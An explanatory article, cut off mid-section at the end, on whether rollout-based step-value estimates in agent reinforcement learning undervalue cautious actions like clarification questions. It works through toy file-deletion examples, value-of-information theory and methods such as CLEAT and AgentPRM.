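# Whether step values estimated from rollouts punish cautious actions such as asking for clarification

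## How steps are scored by rollouts, and which actions count as cautious

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task over many turns, calling tools or writing messages and reading the results. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Often the only score is an outcome reward, which rates the final result and gives little information about individual steps in a long task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-repair set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 makes an attempt fail, the dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty as the wrong call. Credit assignment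 is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the result.

One common way to score a step is to have the agent continue from it many times and count how many continuations succeed. Each continuation is called a rollout.

Rollouts may give low scores to cautious actions such as asking the user a question. A question finishes no work by itself. It helps only if the agent uses the reply well, and the agent whose continuations set the score may be bad at that. The low score may mean that rollout scores are biased against caution. It may also be correct, since a question is worth little to an agent that cannot use the answer, or the problem may be a reward that penalizes wrong guesses too lightly.

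### The value of a step

Suppose a user tells an office agent to delete the old reports from a shared folder. "Old" might mean everything from before 2024, or it might mean drafts that a later version has replaced, whatever their date. The agent can't tell from the request which one the user means. It can open the folder and start working, choosing an interpretation as it goes, or it can ask the user. The outcome reward is 1 if the right files are gone and the rest remain, and 0 otherwise.

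The model in training is the policy, written π: a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, in light of everything in the conversation so far. That history is the state, s. With R for the outcome reward, three quantities matter:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s,\ a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\right]$$

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

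The step value Q is the expected success rate after taking action a and then letting the policy π finish. The state value V is the average of Q over the actions the policy would take in that state. The advantage A is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses these definitions for the steps of a mathematical solution, and the agent literature has adopted them.

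The folder example can be worked through with invented numbers. If the agent starts work without asking, it picks an interpretation at random and succeeds half the time, so Q is 0.5. If it asks, the user answers truthfully, but the agent often mishandles the answer and deletes the right files only five times in eight, so Q is 0.625. If it asks in 20% of attempts, V is 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.525. The advantage of asking is therefore +0.1, and the advantage of starting work is −0.025.

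The superscript π matters because the value of 0.625 depends on both the question and this agent. The same question would have a value of 1 for an agent that always acted correctly on the reply, and 0.5 for one that ignored it. A policy's answer use is how reliably it acts correctly on the information that a cautious action brings.

### Sampling the continuations

Nobody can compute these expectations exactly for a language model, so trainers estimate them:

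1. Run the agent on a task and stop just after the step in question.
2. Save the state at that point, including anything the environment holds outside the text.
3. Let π continue from there to the end of the task N times, with enough randomness that the continuations differ.
4. Give each continuation its outcome reward and average the N rewards. The average is the estimate of Q.

To compute an advantage, the trainer must also consider other actions the policy might have taken from the same state. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) forks several sibling rollouts from one turn, samples the action at that turn separately for each, and subtracts the siblings' mean reward from each rollout's reward.

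Saving the state is easy in mathematics. *VinePPO* (2024) feeds the partial solution back into the model, which works because the text is the whole state. With a user in the loop, the text is not enough because it never includes the user's intent. Zhang distinguishes re-feeding text from restoring the environment for a similar reason, and proves that without restoration (or strong assumptions about the logged data), even the sign of a step's credit can be impossible to determine from history, action and outcome. In the folder case, the trainer has to restore the simulated user, the program that answers the agent's questions during training, with its intent intact. If the simulated user makes up a new intent in each rollout while the grader keeps checking against the old one, the replies mislead the agent and the question gets an unfairly low score.

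With a faithful restoration, the average score is unbiased but still noisy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* that k rollouts can produce only k + 1 different scores, and that the error is largest when the true success rate is near one half. A request with two equally likely readings puts the agent in exactly this situation. With eight rollouts for each action in the folder example, the standard error of the difference between asking and starting work is about 0.25, twice the true gap of 0.125. It takes around 125 rollouts of each action for the gap to equal two standard errors. This noise is not biased against caution, but it makes a single low score for a question weak evidence about the question's true value.

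### From mathematics to agents

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used rollouts to train a process reward model, which predicts a score for each step of a solution, without paying people to label the steps. A separate "completer" model generated eight continuations from each step. The step's soft label was the share of continuations that reached the right answer, and its hard label was 1 if any did and 0 if none did.

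The soft label estimates Q for the completer, the chance that one continuation succeeds. The hard label is 1 if at least one of N continuations succeeds, which has probability 1 − (1 − Q)^N. In the folder example, with N = 8, this probability is 0.996 for starting work and 0.9996 for asking. Both actions get a 1 nearly every time, so hard labels can hide the benefit of asking even when the agent uses the reply fairly well.

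Two 2025 papers, both using the name AgentPRM, applied process reward models to agents. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025), the agent plays each task several times, and the trainer groups trajectories that pass through the same state and action and averages their returns. This avoids restarting from saved states. A process reward model learns to predict those averages, the policy trains against the model, and the cycle repeats with fresh rollouts. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, three rounds raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1%. The grouping suits a game with short stock commands such as "go to shelf 1". A free-text question to a user is seldom worded the same way twice, so its average would probably rest on a single trajectory.

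*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes restart-and-sample scoring with the hard label, then replaces it with temporal-difference estimation to reduce computation and variance. The new method corrects the model's score for a step using its scores for later steps in the same trajectory, with the real outcome reward as the anchor at the end. On the shopping simulator WebShop, rollout labels took 1.9 times as many sampled tokens as the new method and gave 70.5% success in the widest search, against 76.0%. The paper also gives an example similar to caution, in which an agent trying to post a comment must first leave the page to log in. This detour looks like a retreat but is necessary, and a step value credits it provided that the policy reliably returns to the page.

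More recent agent methods build the branching into training. *AT²PO* (2026) grows a tree of rollouts and estimates each turn's value from its descendants, giving more weight to branches where the policy is more uncertain.

### Training on whole trajectories

Most training of language models still defaults to returns from complete trajectories rather than step scores, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which raises or lowers the probability of each action in proportion to an estimated advantage, and clips the update so that no probability moves too far at once. In the simplest setting, the estimate is the return collected after the action minus a second network's prediction of that return. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops the second network.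 GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of that answer.

These methods never ask what a clarification question in particular was worth, so they might seem to have no bearing on rollout scores. They do, because of a short piece of algebra. Setlur and colleagues consider paying the policy a bonus for each step on top of the outcome reward. The bonus is α times the step's advantage under some scoring policy μ. The quantity that then multiplies the gradient of log π(a | s) is

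$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

Now let the policy score itself, so that μ = π. The advantage differs from Q only by V, and V does not depend on the action, so its contribution vanishes on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,V^{\pi}(s)\right]=V^{\pi}(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=V^{\pi}(s)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

Q and A therefore give the same expected gradient, and the bonus multiplies the outcome-only gradient by 1 + α. The direction is unchanged. (Setlur and colleagues draw the moral that the scoring should come from a different policy, which they call a prover.)

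If asking scores below an agent's average behaviour in its own rollouts, plain outcome training therefore also discourages asking, even without step scores. And if agents trained on outcomes alone learn to ask good questions, accurate scores from their own rollouts would also have encouraged those questions. Experiments with PPO and GRPO therefore provide limited evidence about step values.

The equivalence holds for averages, and single trajectories can be badly off. Li and colleagues split the trajectory-level signal at a given turn into three parts:

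$$R-\mathbb{E}[R]=\underbrace{R-Q^{\pi}(s,a)}_{\text{luck afterwards}}+\underbrace{A^{\pi}(s,a)}_{\text{the turn itself}}+\underbrace{V^{\pi}(s)-\mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{position beforehand}}$$

A sensible question followed by a blunder gets a negative signal. Over many samples, the luck in what follows the question averages to zero, and the position term drops out of the expected gradient for the same reason that V did. The noise remains, as does GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each task counts. The noise may still hurt training. Li and colleagues report a 21.5% improvement over trajectory-level baselines, though their method changes several things at once. For example, it trains the last turn first and works backwards, so the continuations used to score an early turn come from a policy already trained on the later turns.

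The link between step scores and outcome training does not hold in some common uses of the scores, such as search. In beam search, an agent proposes several next steps, a process reward model scores them, and the search keeps only the top few. Setlur and colleagues give a case where the search keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05, because it starts from a promising position, and drops a step that raises the chance by 0.20 from a poorer position. If a clarifying question scores slightly below its rivals, gradient training would lower its probability a little, and the probability can rise again once the agent gets better at using replies. But beam search drops the question every time, and the agent learns nothing from this.

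A process reward model fitted to an older policy is another exception to the equivalence. Its scores reflect how well that older policy used replies, and they don't change as the current policy improves. Choudhury retrains the model every round and keeps each new policy close to the last, but in a run with 10,000 rollouts, success still fell from 82% to 70% while the predicted process reward kept rising. That failure didn't involve questions to users, but it shows how far stale scores can drift from outcomes within one round. *DeepSeekMath* raises the same concern about old reward models and retrains its own as the policy changes. The equivalence never applies to *Math-Shepherd*'s labels, because the completer generates the continuations.

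### Four cautious actions

"Caution" covers several different things an agent can do, and what happens next is the best way to tell them apart.

An agent asks a clarification question to get information that the user's request left out, for example, "Do you mean everything before 2024, or only the replaced drafts?" The user replies with information about their intent, and the agent still has all the work to do.

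An agent that asks for confirmation has already settled on a plan. For example, it shows the user a list of 40 files it is about to delete and waits for a yes or no. If the user says yes, the agent only has to carry out the plan. If the user says no, it has to find another plan, which is easy if the request had two possible readings and hard if it had ten.

In a verification step, the agent checks something in the environment without asking the user. For example, it runs tests on its code, or opens a file to see whether a later version exists before deleting the draft. The check helps mostly when it turns up a problem, and then only if the agent changes course.

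For all three, write o for whatever comes back. The step value is an average over the possibilities:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_o P(o\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s,a,o)$$

Any benefit of the action is counted only through the V on the right, which is the policy's own success rate once it has the reply or result. In decision theory, the value of information is the gain in expected reward from learning something before acting, and its calculation would use the best available use of o instead.

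Setlur and colleagues, and later Xi and colleagues, compute an advantage as the difference between the scores of two successive steps. This shortcut is valid when each action determines the next state, but the user's reply o is random. The step after a question therefore gets credit or blame for whichever reply arrived. These errors average out over replies, so they add noise to the score but don't bias it.

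All of this assumes that somebody answers the agent's questions. The four environments in the AgentPRM papers (ALFWorld, WebShop, BabyAI and TextCraft) have no user who replies. Asking a question there would use up one of a limited number of turns and return nothing useful, so a low score would be accurate.

Abstention differs from the other cautious actions because it ends the task. For example, the agent reports that it cannot tell which files the user means and leaves the folder alone. There is no continuation to sample, so the step value is the reward the designer has assigned to stopping. If only a completed deletion earns a reward, abstaining has a value of 0 under every policy, however well that policy uses information.

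## The argument that a policy's own continuations undervalue caution

In decision theory, the value of a clarification question depends on what a competent decision maker could do with the reply. A value estimated from rollouts depends instead on what the policy in training does with it, and that policy may miss details in the reply, lose track of it twenty turns later, or continue with its original interpretation. The argument that rollout estimates are biased against caution rests on this difference.

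### What a reply is worth to an ideal decision maker

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "the budget draft" and the folder holds two, one from March and one from May. Nothing in the conversation favours either file. The outcome reward is 1 for deleting the right one and 0 for deleting the wrong one, so a guess earns 0.5 on average. An ideal agent that is told which file the user means earns 1. The user's reply therefore raises its expected reward by 0.5, so it should ask if the penalty for asking is smaller than that.

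In general, write d for a decision and o for a possible reply. The value of information is

$$\mathrm{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_d \mathbb{E}[R\mid d,o]\right]-\max_d \mathbb{E}[R\mid d].$$

In the left-hand term, the decision maker can choose again after each reply, while in the right-hand term it chooses once with no reply. The difference can't be negative, because a decision maker who gets a reply can still ignore it and make the best uninformed choice. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, trace the idea to Ronald Howard's 1966 information value theory. For tasks with many steps, they define the value of information as the value of the best plan that responds to observations minus the value of the best plan that ignores them.

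The statistician David Blackwell gave a more general result. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he called one source of information more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets the decision maker achieve anything the other would. A source meets this condition whenever adding random noise to its output can reproduce the other source. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he proved that the two conditions are equivalent, without the earlier restriction to finitely many outcomes. Silence is the least informative source because anyone can reproduce it by ignoring a reply, so a reply never hurts an ideal decision maker when asking carries no penalty.

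This guarantee requires that asking carries no penalty and leaves the files as they were. It also requires a decision maker who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and then picks the best action. This last requirement may not hold in a rollout, because the policy may not pick the best action. *SCAN* (2025) makes the same point about mathematical reasoning, where rollouts can mislabel a correct step because the completer makes mistakes.

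### Two files and one question

Now let the question cost 0.1, for the user's time. Let u be the policy's answer use, here the probability that it acts correctly on the reply. Otherwise it ignores the reply and guesses. The two step values are

$$Q^{\pi}(\text{ask})=u\cdot 1+(1-u)\cdot 0.5-0.1=0.4+0.5u,\qquad Q^{\pi}(\text{guess})=0.5.$$

| Answer use u | Asking, at a cost of 0.1 | Asking, free | Guessing |
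|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The same question to the same user scores 0.45 at u = 0.1 and 0.9 at u = 1. The break-even point is u = 0.2, so training on the score at u = 0.1 makes the agent ask less.

For any guess that succeeds with probability p and any question that costs c, asking is worth p + u(1 − p) − c. It beats guessing only if

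$$u>\frac{c}{1-p}.$$

The more likely a guess is to succeed, the higher u must be for asking to be worthwhile. With c still at 0.1, u must exceed 0.5 when the guess succeeds 80% of the time. At 90% the threshold is 1, so even an ideal agent has no reason to ask. The objection to rollouts therefore applies only when c/(1 − p) is below 1 and the policy's u is below c/(1 − p).

The penalty for asking matters as much as how the agent uses the answer, and it varies widely between training set-ups. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount from the training reward for every question. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for teaching agents when to ask, uses the benchmark's penalty for a question if one is specified and otherwise sets it to zero. Discounting can also penalize questions. *ATLaS* (2025), which uses rollouts to find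 the critical steps in agent trajectories, discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step. If a question adds one step, the expected reward falls by about 1%, and in the two-file case asking would be worthwhile once u passed roughly 0.01. A tight limit on turns can reduce the expected reward far more, because a question may use up the turn that the agent needed to finish.

When asking lowers the reward by 0.1, the low score also keeps the agent from reaching a better policy. An agent that never asks gets a reward of 0.5 regardless of u. If it starts asking while u is 0.1, its reward falls to 0.45. If it gets better at using replies but never asks, its reward stays at 0.5. It reaches 0.9 only by making both changes, and a score for the question alone credits just one of them. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a training trap of this kind in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement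 Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, in which weak use of answers hides the credit due to informative actions.

Whether real policies have answer use this low is an empirical question. A u of 0.1 would be surprising when the reply names one of two files, because such a reply is easy to follow. A reply is harder to use when it has to shape many later choices. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO to ask simulated users five questions about how they like explanations to be written. When users gave different answers to the same question, the model changed its next question in 0% to 28% of cases, depending on the dataset. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it asked every user the same questions.

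This is suggestive, but it doesn't measure u, because the model can still make good use of the answers to a fixed questionnaire when it predicts the user's preferences at the end. But the final results in the same study are also poor. A baseline that asked nothing and assumed average preferences did better than the trained model on three of the four datasets. On CSQA, it closed 72% of the distance between a generic response and one written with full knowledge of the user, against 55% for the trained model. The questions were partly to blame. In a sample of eight users, each user answered four of the five questions by saying they had no strong preference. A low rollout score for one of those questions would have accurately reflected the quality of the question as well as the ability of the agent.

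### Credited too little, or punished

If asking carries no penalty, the two-file question is worth 0.5 + 0.5u, which is never less than the value of guessing. At u = 0.1 its advantage is 0.05, compared with 0.5 for an ideal agent. In general, the advantage of an unpenalized question over guessing is u(1 − p), exactly u times its value of information. Rollouts therefore undervalue the question but still favor it over guessing, so gradient training still makes asking more likely, though slowly. Huang and colleagues give the limiting case, in which two policies receive the same relevant answer without penalty, and one follows it while the other ignores it. The answer is worth 0.5 to the first policy and 0 to the second, so even the second does no worse by asking than by proceeding.

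To push the score below the guess, a question must either cost something or lead the agent astray. The model so far assumes that an agent that fails to use the reply falls back on its guess. Suppose instead that with probability m it reads the reply backwards, for example by taking "not the March one" for an instruction to delete the March file. The value of asking becomes

$$Q^{\pi}(\text{ask})=p+u(1-p)-mp-c.$$

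With two equally likely files and no penalty for asking, asking now does worse than guessing whenever the agent reverses replies more often than it uses them. When the guess is already good, a few reversals are enough to cancel the benefit of asking. If p is 0.9, an agent that follows nine replies in ten and reverses the tenth gains nothing by asking.

*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) reviews related results from economics showing that a decision maker who underreacts to evidence is never worse off with some information than with none, while one who overreacts can be. In the paper's example, acting yields 20 in one state of the world and loses 30 in the other, while not acting yields 0, so acting makes sense only when the decision maker is more than 60% confident of the first state. The decision maker starts at 50%. A signal that should raise its confidence to about 56%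 instead raises it to 62.5%, so it acts, at an expected loss of about 1.9.

Over-reacting to the user's answer does no harm in the two-file task, because the agent chooses the file it leans towards however strong the lean. It can do harm if the agent also has the option of leaving the folder alone and there is a penalty for a wrong deletion. If the user writes "probably March, but check with Ana", the agent has a reason to wait, and if it deletes the March file at once it may do worse than if it had never asked.

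A policy that under-reacts to answers can also undervalue the more informative of two questions. Whitmeyer considers a decision maker that moves only halfway from its starting belief to the correct one. In one decision problem, it earns 5 on average from a coarse signal but about 4.6 from a strictly more informative one. The extra detail splits the good news into strong and weak news, and the decision maker fails to act on the weak news. An ideal decision maker would earn 5 from either signal. Rollouts from a policy that under-reacts in this way would give a higher value to the less informative question, even if asking carried no penalty and the policy never misread the answer. Whitmeyer also proves that, within a broad class of ways to update beliefs, only Bayes' rule always makes more information at least as good as less and makes it strictly better in some decision.

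There is some evidence that asking can backfire. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which 29% of frontier models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to a response that suited the user less well than a generic one. That figure doesn't separate misread replies from badly chosen questions, but it shows that a question can do harm even when asking it carries no penalty.

### When the ranking flips

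Low answer use is not the only fault a rollout picks up. The policy also makes mistakes after acting directly, and these lower the score of the direct action. Let Q* be the value of an action followed by the best possible play. No policy can beat the best play, so every action has a shortfall

$$L(a)=Q^{*}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ge 0.$$

When asking is truly better, the rollouts rank it below guessing only if

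$$L(\text{ask})-L(\text{guess})>Q^{*}(\text{ask})-Q^{*}(\text{guess}).$$

For rollouts to rank guessing above asking, the policy's later mistakes must lower the estimate for asking more than the estimate for guessing, by a margin larger than asking's true advantage. In the two-file example that advantage is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Later mistakes don't affect the estimate for guessing, because the job ends with the deletion. They lower the estimate for asking by 0.5(1 − u), which exceeds 0.4 when u is below 0.2, the same threshold as before.

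It may seem that general clumsiness would affect both sides equally and leave the ranking alone. But suppose the deletion is only the start of a longer job, and the agent completes the rest with probability r whichever way it began. Asking is then worth r[p + u(1 − p)] − c and guessing is worth rp, so asking wins only if

$$u>\frac{c}{r(1-p)}.$$

In the two-file case, the bar doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 when r = 0.5. An agent that gets each turn right 98% of the time reaches that r after about 34 further turns. At r = 0.2 the bar is 1, so asking can't have the higher value even if the agent follows every reply perfectly. The penalty for asking always applies in full, but the agent benefits from the reply only if it also completes the rest of the job. On a long task, rollouts can therefore penalize a question even when the agent understood and used the reply.

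The inequality can also favour caution. Suppose a skilled agent could work out from the folder's history which draft the user means, so that investigating without asking succeeds 95% of the time. The true ranking then places investigating above asking, which has a value of 0.9. A weaker agent misreads the history and succeeds only half the time when it investigates, but it follows a plain reply well enough for asking to score 0.8. Its rollouts therefore wrongly rank asking above investigating. The argument for a general bias depends on typical agents handling replies worse than direct work. It does not apply to abstention, which has no continuation to sample.

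### Noise from eight rollouts

The step values so far have been exact, but a trainer has to estimate them from rollouts. With eight rollouts per action, the standard error is about 0.18 for an action that succeeds about half the time, and again about 0.25 for the difference between two such actions. At u = 0.1, asking is truly worse than guessing by 0.05, yet binomial probabilities show it coming out ahead in 48% of comparisons. At u = 0.3, asking is truly better by 0.05 but comes out behind in 36%. The trainer would need about 800 rollouts of each action for a gap of 0.05 to equal two standard errors.

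The same difficulty appears in older work on games. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025), a backgammon study from the 1990s that appeared online much later, reports that candidate moves often differ in value by about 0.01 and that telling them apart takes 10,000 or more trials each. That many trials is practical in backgammon but not in an agent task with a simulated user and dozens of tool calls. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2018), in *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*, observed that most of the sampling effort went to states where the actions had equal values, or values so close that separating them needed a prohibitive number of rollouts. They propose giving each state only as many rollouts as are needed to compare its actions.

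The noise is also worst for the agents that most need a clear signal. Huang and colleagues write the variance of the comparison as the sum of a term for asking and a term for proceeding, each divided by its number of rollouts. An agent that always uses the reply always succeeds after asking, so its asking term is zero. The gap between its two actions is 0.4, and eight rollouts rank them correctly 99.6% of the time. An agent with a low u has a small gap and nearly the largest possible variance.

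Over thousands of prompts this noise largely cancels, but it does more harm when a trainer acts on single comparisons. *ATLaS* marks a step as critical when a difference in estimated values exceeds 0.1. With eight rollouts per action, an action that succeeds half the time would appear to beat an equally good one by more than 0.1 in 40% of comparisons.

### One fixed intent per prompt

Simulated users usually have a fixed intent. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), for instance, trains a model against a simulator that has access to the user's hidden intent, and scores the model against a set target. In the two-file case, the user in one training prompt might always want the March draft deleted. An agent that habitually deletes the older file would then guess correctly in all eight rollouts and score 1, while asking would score at most 0.9. On this prompt, rollouts would value asking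 below guessing even for an agent that uses every reply.

On another prompt, the user wants the May draft deleted. There the habitual guess scores 0 and the question scores 0.9. The question scores 0.1 lower than the guess in one case and 0.9 higher in the other, so its average advantage is 0.4. Huang and colleagues deliberately hold the user's goal fixed within each comparison so that the difference reflects the question and not a change of user. Averaging over users then gives the right value, and their value model has to learn that average because it isn't given the user's goal.

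Lucky guesses cause a lasting problem when something distorts the average over lucky and unlucky cases, such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose an agent follows the user's reply when it asks and always deletes the older file when it guesses, and it does each in half its attempts at every prompt. Where the guess is right, asking earns 0.9 and guessing earns 1, so asking has an advantage of −1 after the division. Where the guess is wrong, asking earns 0.9 and guessing earns 0, so asking has an advantage of +1. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, these advantages cancel, and training doesn't push the agent towards asking even though asking earns 0.4 more on average. If the guess is right on 60% of prompts, training pushes the agent towards guessing, even though asking earns 0.9 and guessing averages 0.6. The cancellation is no longer exact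 if the agent's guesses vary between attempts. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the division.

Repeated prompts could cause a similar problem. If the agent repeatedly sees the same request with the same hidden intent, it can memorise the right file. As p for that prompt approaches 1, the threshold c/(1 − p) rises above 1, and asking lowers the agent's expected reward. The scores are then accurate for the training set but wrong for a new user whose intent the agent has never seen.

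### The "any success" label

The hard label in *Math-Shepherd* changes the comparison again, because it gives a step full marks if any of its rollouts succeeds. *Math-Shepherd* trained its reward model on this label because it fitted a standard language-modelling set-up. When checked against 160 hand-labelled steps, the label was 86% accurate with four rollouts and less accurate with more, which *Math-Shepherd* attributed to false positives. A lucky guess at an ambiguous request is one such false positive. In 2025, *SCAN* still counted a step as correct if any of its rollouts succeeded.

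If the agent guesses afresh in every rollout, the label hides the benefit of asking, as it did in the folder example. With eight rollouts, guessing gets 0.996 and asking gets 0.998 at u = 0.1. The label also leaves out the burden of the question. If the trainer subtracts 0.1 to account for it, asking gets at most 0.9 and scores below guessing at every value of u. Any deduction above 0.004 has this effect.

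For an agent with a fixed habit, the label instead exaggerates the value of asking. Guessing earns a label of 1 on the lucky prompts and 0 on the unlucky ones, for an average of 0.5. After a question, an unlucky prompt earns a 1 if at least one rollout uses the reply. When each rollout has a 10% chance of doing so (u = 0.1), this happens in 57% of sets of eight. Asking then averages 0.78, or 0.68 after the cost, and the break-even point falls from u = 0.2 to about 0.03. The same label can therefore hide nearly all the value of a question or greatly exaggerate it, depending on whether the agent's guesses vary. If the share of successful rollouts is used instead, the average value for either kind of agent is 0.4 + 0.5u for asking, after the cost, and 0.5 for guessing.

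## The argument that the agent's own values are the right ones

An agent that can't use a reply gains nothing by asking for it, and the user has still spent time answering. Defenders of rollout values therefore say a low score for such a question is correct. In their view, the score should reflect what the agent doing the job can do with the reply, even if an ideal decision maker might use it well. If the agent later gets better at using replies, the question will score higher in new rollouts. Huang and colleagues have developed this position furthest, in their training method CLEAT.

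In *LHAW* (2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues list three harms of useless questions: they interrupt the user, delay the work, and reduce the user's trust in an agent that asks too much. They deleted information from the instructions of existing agent tasks and gave several models a tool for asking a simulated user. On software repair tasks, the tool raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 points but did not raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's, though Sonnet used it in only 11% of attempts. On a benchmark of general tool use, both models gained 32 points, but Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question. Each model wrote its own questions, so these figures don't separate how good the questions were from how well the model used the answers. They still show that the value of being able to ask depends heavily on the agent. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance on software tasks often levels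 off or falls as the number of questions grows.

The alternative is to score a question by its value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that the agent ask whenever this value exceeds the penalty for asking. But calculating it requires finding the best decision after each reply. The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) samples K candidate actions from a model, so its guarantee about the benefit of asking assumes that each sample is close to the best action with probability at least 1 − δ. All K samples can miss with probability up to δ^K, which is 43% for δ = 0.9 and eight samples. The value of the question therefore still depends on how competently the model acts once it has the reply.

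### Asking compared with proceeding

CLEAT scores a question by comparing two ways to continue from the same interaction history h. In one, the agent asks for a particular piece of information z, such as a travel date, and then continues under its current policy π. In the other, the agent proceeds under π without being told to ask. Huang and colleagues call the difference in expected return the residual query value:

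$$g_{\pi}(h,z)=Q^{\pi}(h,\text{ask }z)-V^{\pi}(h).$$

It is essentially the advantage of asking, net of any penalty for the question.

The value is "residual" because an agent that proceeds may still ask a question on its own. In the two-file case, asking is worth 0.4 more than guessing to an agent that always follows the reply. If that agent already asks in 90% of its attempts, forcing it to ask adds only 0.04. A value near zero can therefore mean either that the question is useless or that the agent has already learned to ask it.

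The measure also differs from information gain, which is how much a reply reveals about the user's goal. Suppose an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline can settle the choice, while asking which airline the user prefers may reveal a lot about the user without helping the agent choose.

### Five continuations from one history

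At each history, a fixed procedure lists up to six pieces of missing information, and a template turns any of them into a question. The environment then restores the history and the user's hidden goal, and the current policy plays out five continuations. Two begin by proceeding, two begin with a question favoured by a small "controller" network, and one begins with a different question drawn without the controller's help. The training label for each question is

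$$\widehat g_{\pi}(h,z)=\bar U_{\text{ask }z}-\bar U_{\text{proceed}},$$

where each Ū is the average return of the continuations that began that way.

These labels are noisy. If both ways of continuing succeed half the time, a label computed from two continuations of each has a standard error of 0.5, which is larger than the true gap of 0.4 in the two-file case. The controller has to average out this noise over many histories. Because it minimises squared error, its best prediction is the mean label for a given history and question, which is the residual query value.

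The same five continuations train the policy. For a continuation that began with a question, the advantage is its return minus the average return from proceeding. The two continuations that began by proceeding are compared with each other. The update changes the probability of choosing the question and of every later token the agent wrote, so a continuation in which the agent used the reply well makes it more likely to use replies well in the future.

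Because the controller picks some of the questions, they turn up more often than the policy would choose them. CLEAT corrects for this by multiplying each opening move's contribution by

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},$$

the policy's probability of choosing the move divided by the probability that the move appears among the five continuations. Suppose the policy would ask about the budget 5% of the time, but that question appears in half of the groups. Its weight is then 0.1, and its average contribution is the 5% that the policy itself would have given it. Huang and colleagues prove that the corrected update equals, on average, the one that the policy's own choices would produce at that history. (The proof leaves out clipping and the penalty for drifting from the original model.) The controller therefore gives asking no extra credit. It only decides which questions the agent gets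 to try.

After each round, the policy takes one update and the controller refits to the latest labels, which leaves the controller one update behind the policy it guides. When training ends, CLEAT collects labels from 16 new histories under the final policy and refits the controller once more. At test time, the controller asks its highest-scoring question if the predicted value is above zero, and otherwise hands the rest of the task to the policy.

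### How well it works

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, and tested it in ten settings across four benchmarks, using three random seeds. The tasks included travel planning, customer service with tools, vague instructions, and questions that rest on a false premise. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings. On Travel it scored 63.72, against 42.26 for GRPO and 50.48 for supervised training on demonstrations. Some of the other margins were very small. In the telecom setting CLEAT scored 24.94 and GRPO 24.17, a gap smaller than the standard deviations across seeds, which were about 2 and 3.

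CLEAT differs from GRPO in several ways at once, and some further comparisons help to separate them:

| Training method | Travel | Judging whether an instruction is vague | Questions with a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task training | 26.74 | 65.74 | 57.24 |
| GRPO | 42.26 | 66.05 | 58.67 |
| GRPO with CLEAT's menu of questions | 44.83 | 70.03 | 59.17 |
| CLEAT without controller-guided sampling | 56.17 | 78.95 | 57.28 |
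| CLEAT | 63.72 | 83.95 | 61.27 |

The menu alone helps only a little. On Travel, most of the gain comes with the paired comparisons of asking and proceeding, and guided sampling adds another 7.55 points. On questions with a false premise, the pairs without guided sampling do slightly worse than GRPO. Unlike the GRPO rows, the two CLEAT rows also use the controller at test time. When Huang and colleagues removed the controller from the full method, the Travel score fell to 59.49, so most of the improvement was in the policy.

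Huang and colleagues also replaced the controller's value predictions with an estimate of information gain, changing nothing else. Guidance by own-policy value worked better in all six settings where they tried this, by margins ranging from 0.77 points to 11.67 points in airline customer service. In the airline and telecom settings, guidance by information gain did worse than no guidance. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

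### What happens when the labels go out of date

If the right value of a question is its value to the current agent, it has to be measured again whenever the agent changes. Write t for the training round. The change in a question's value is

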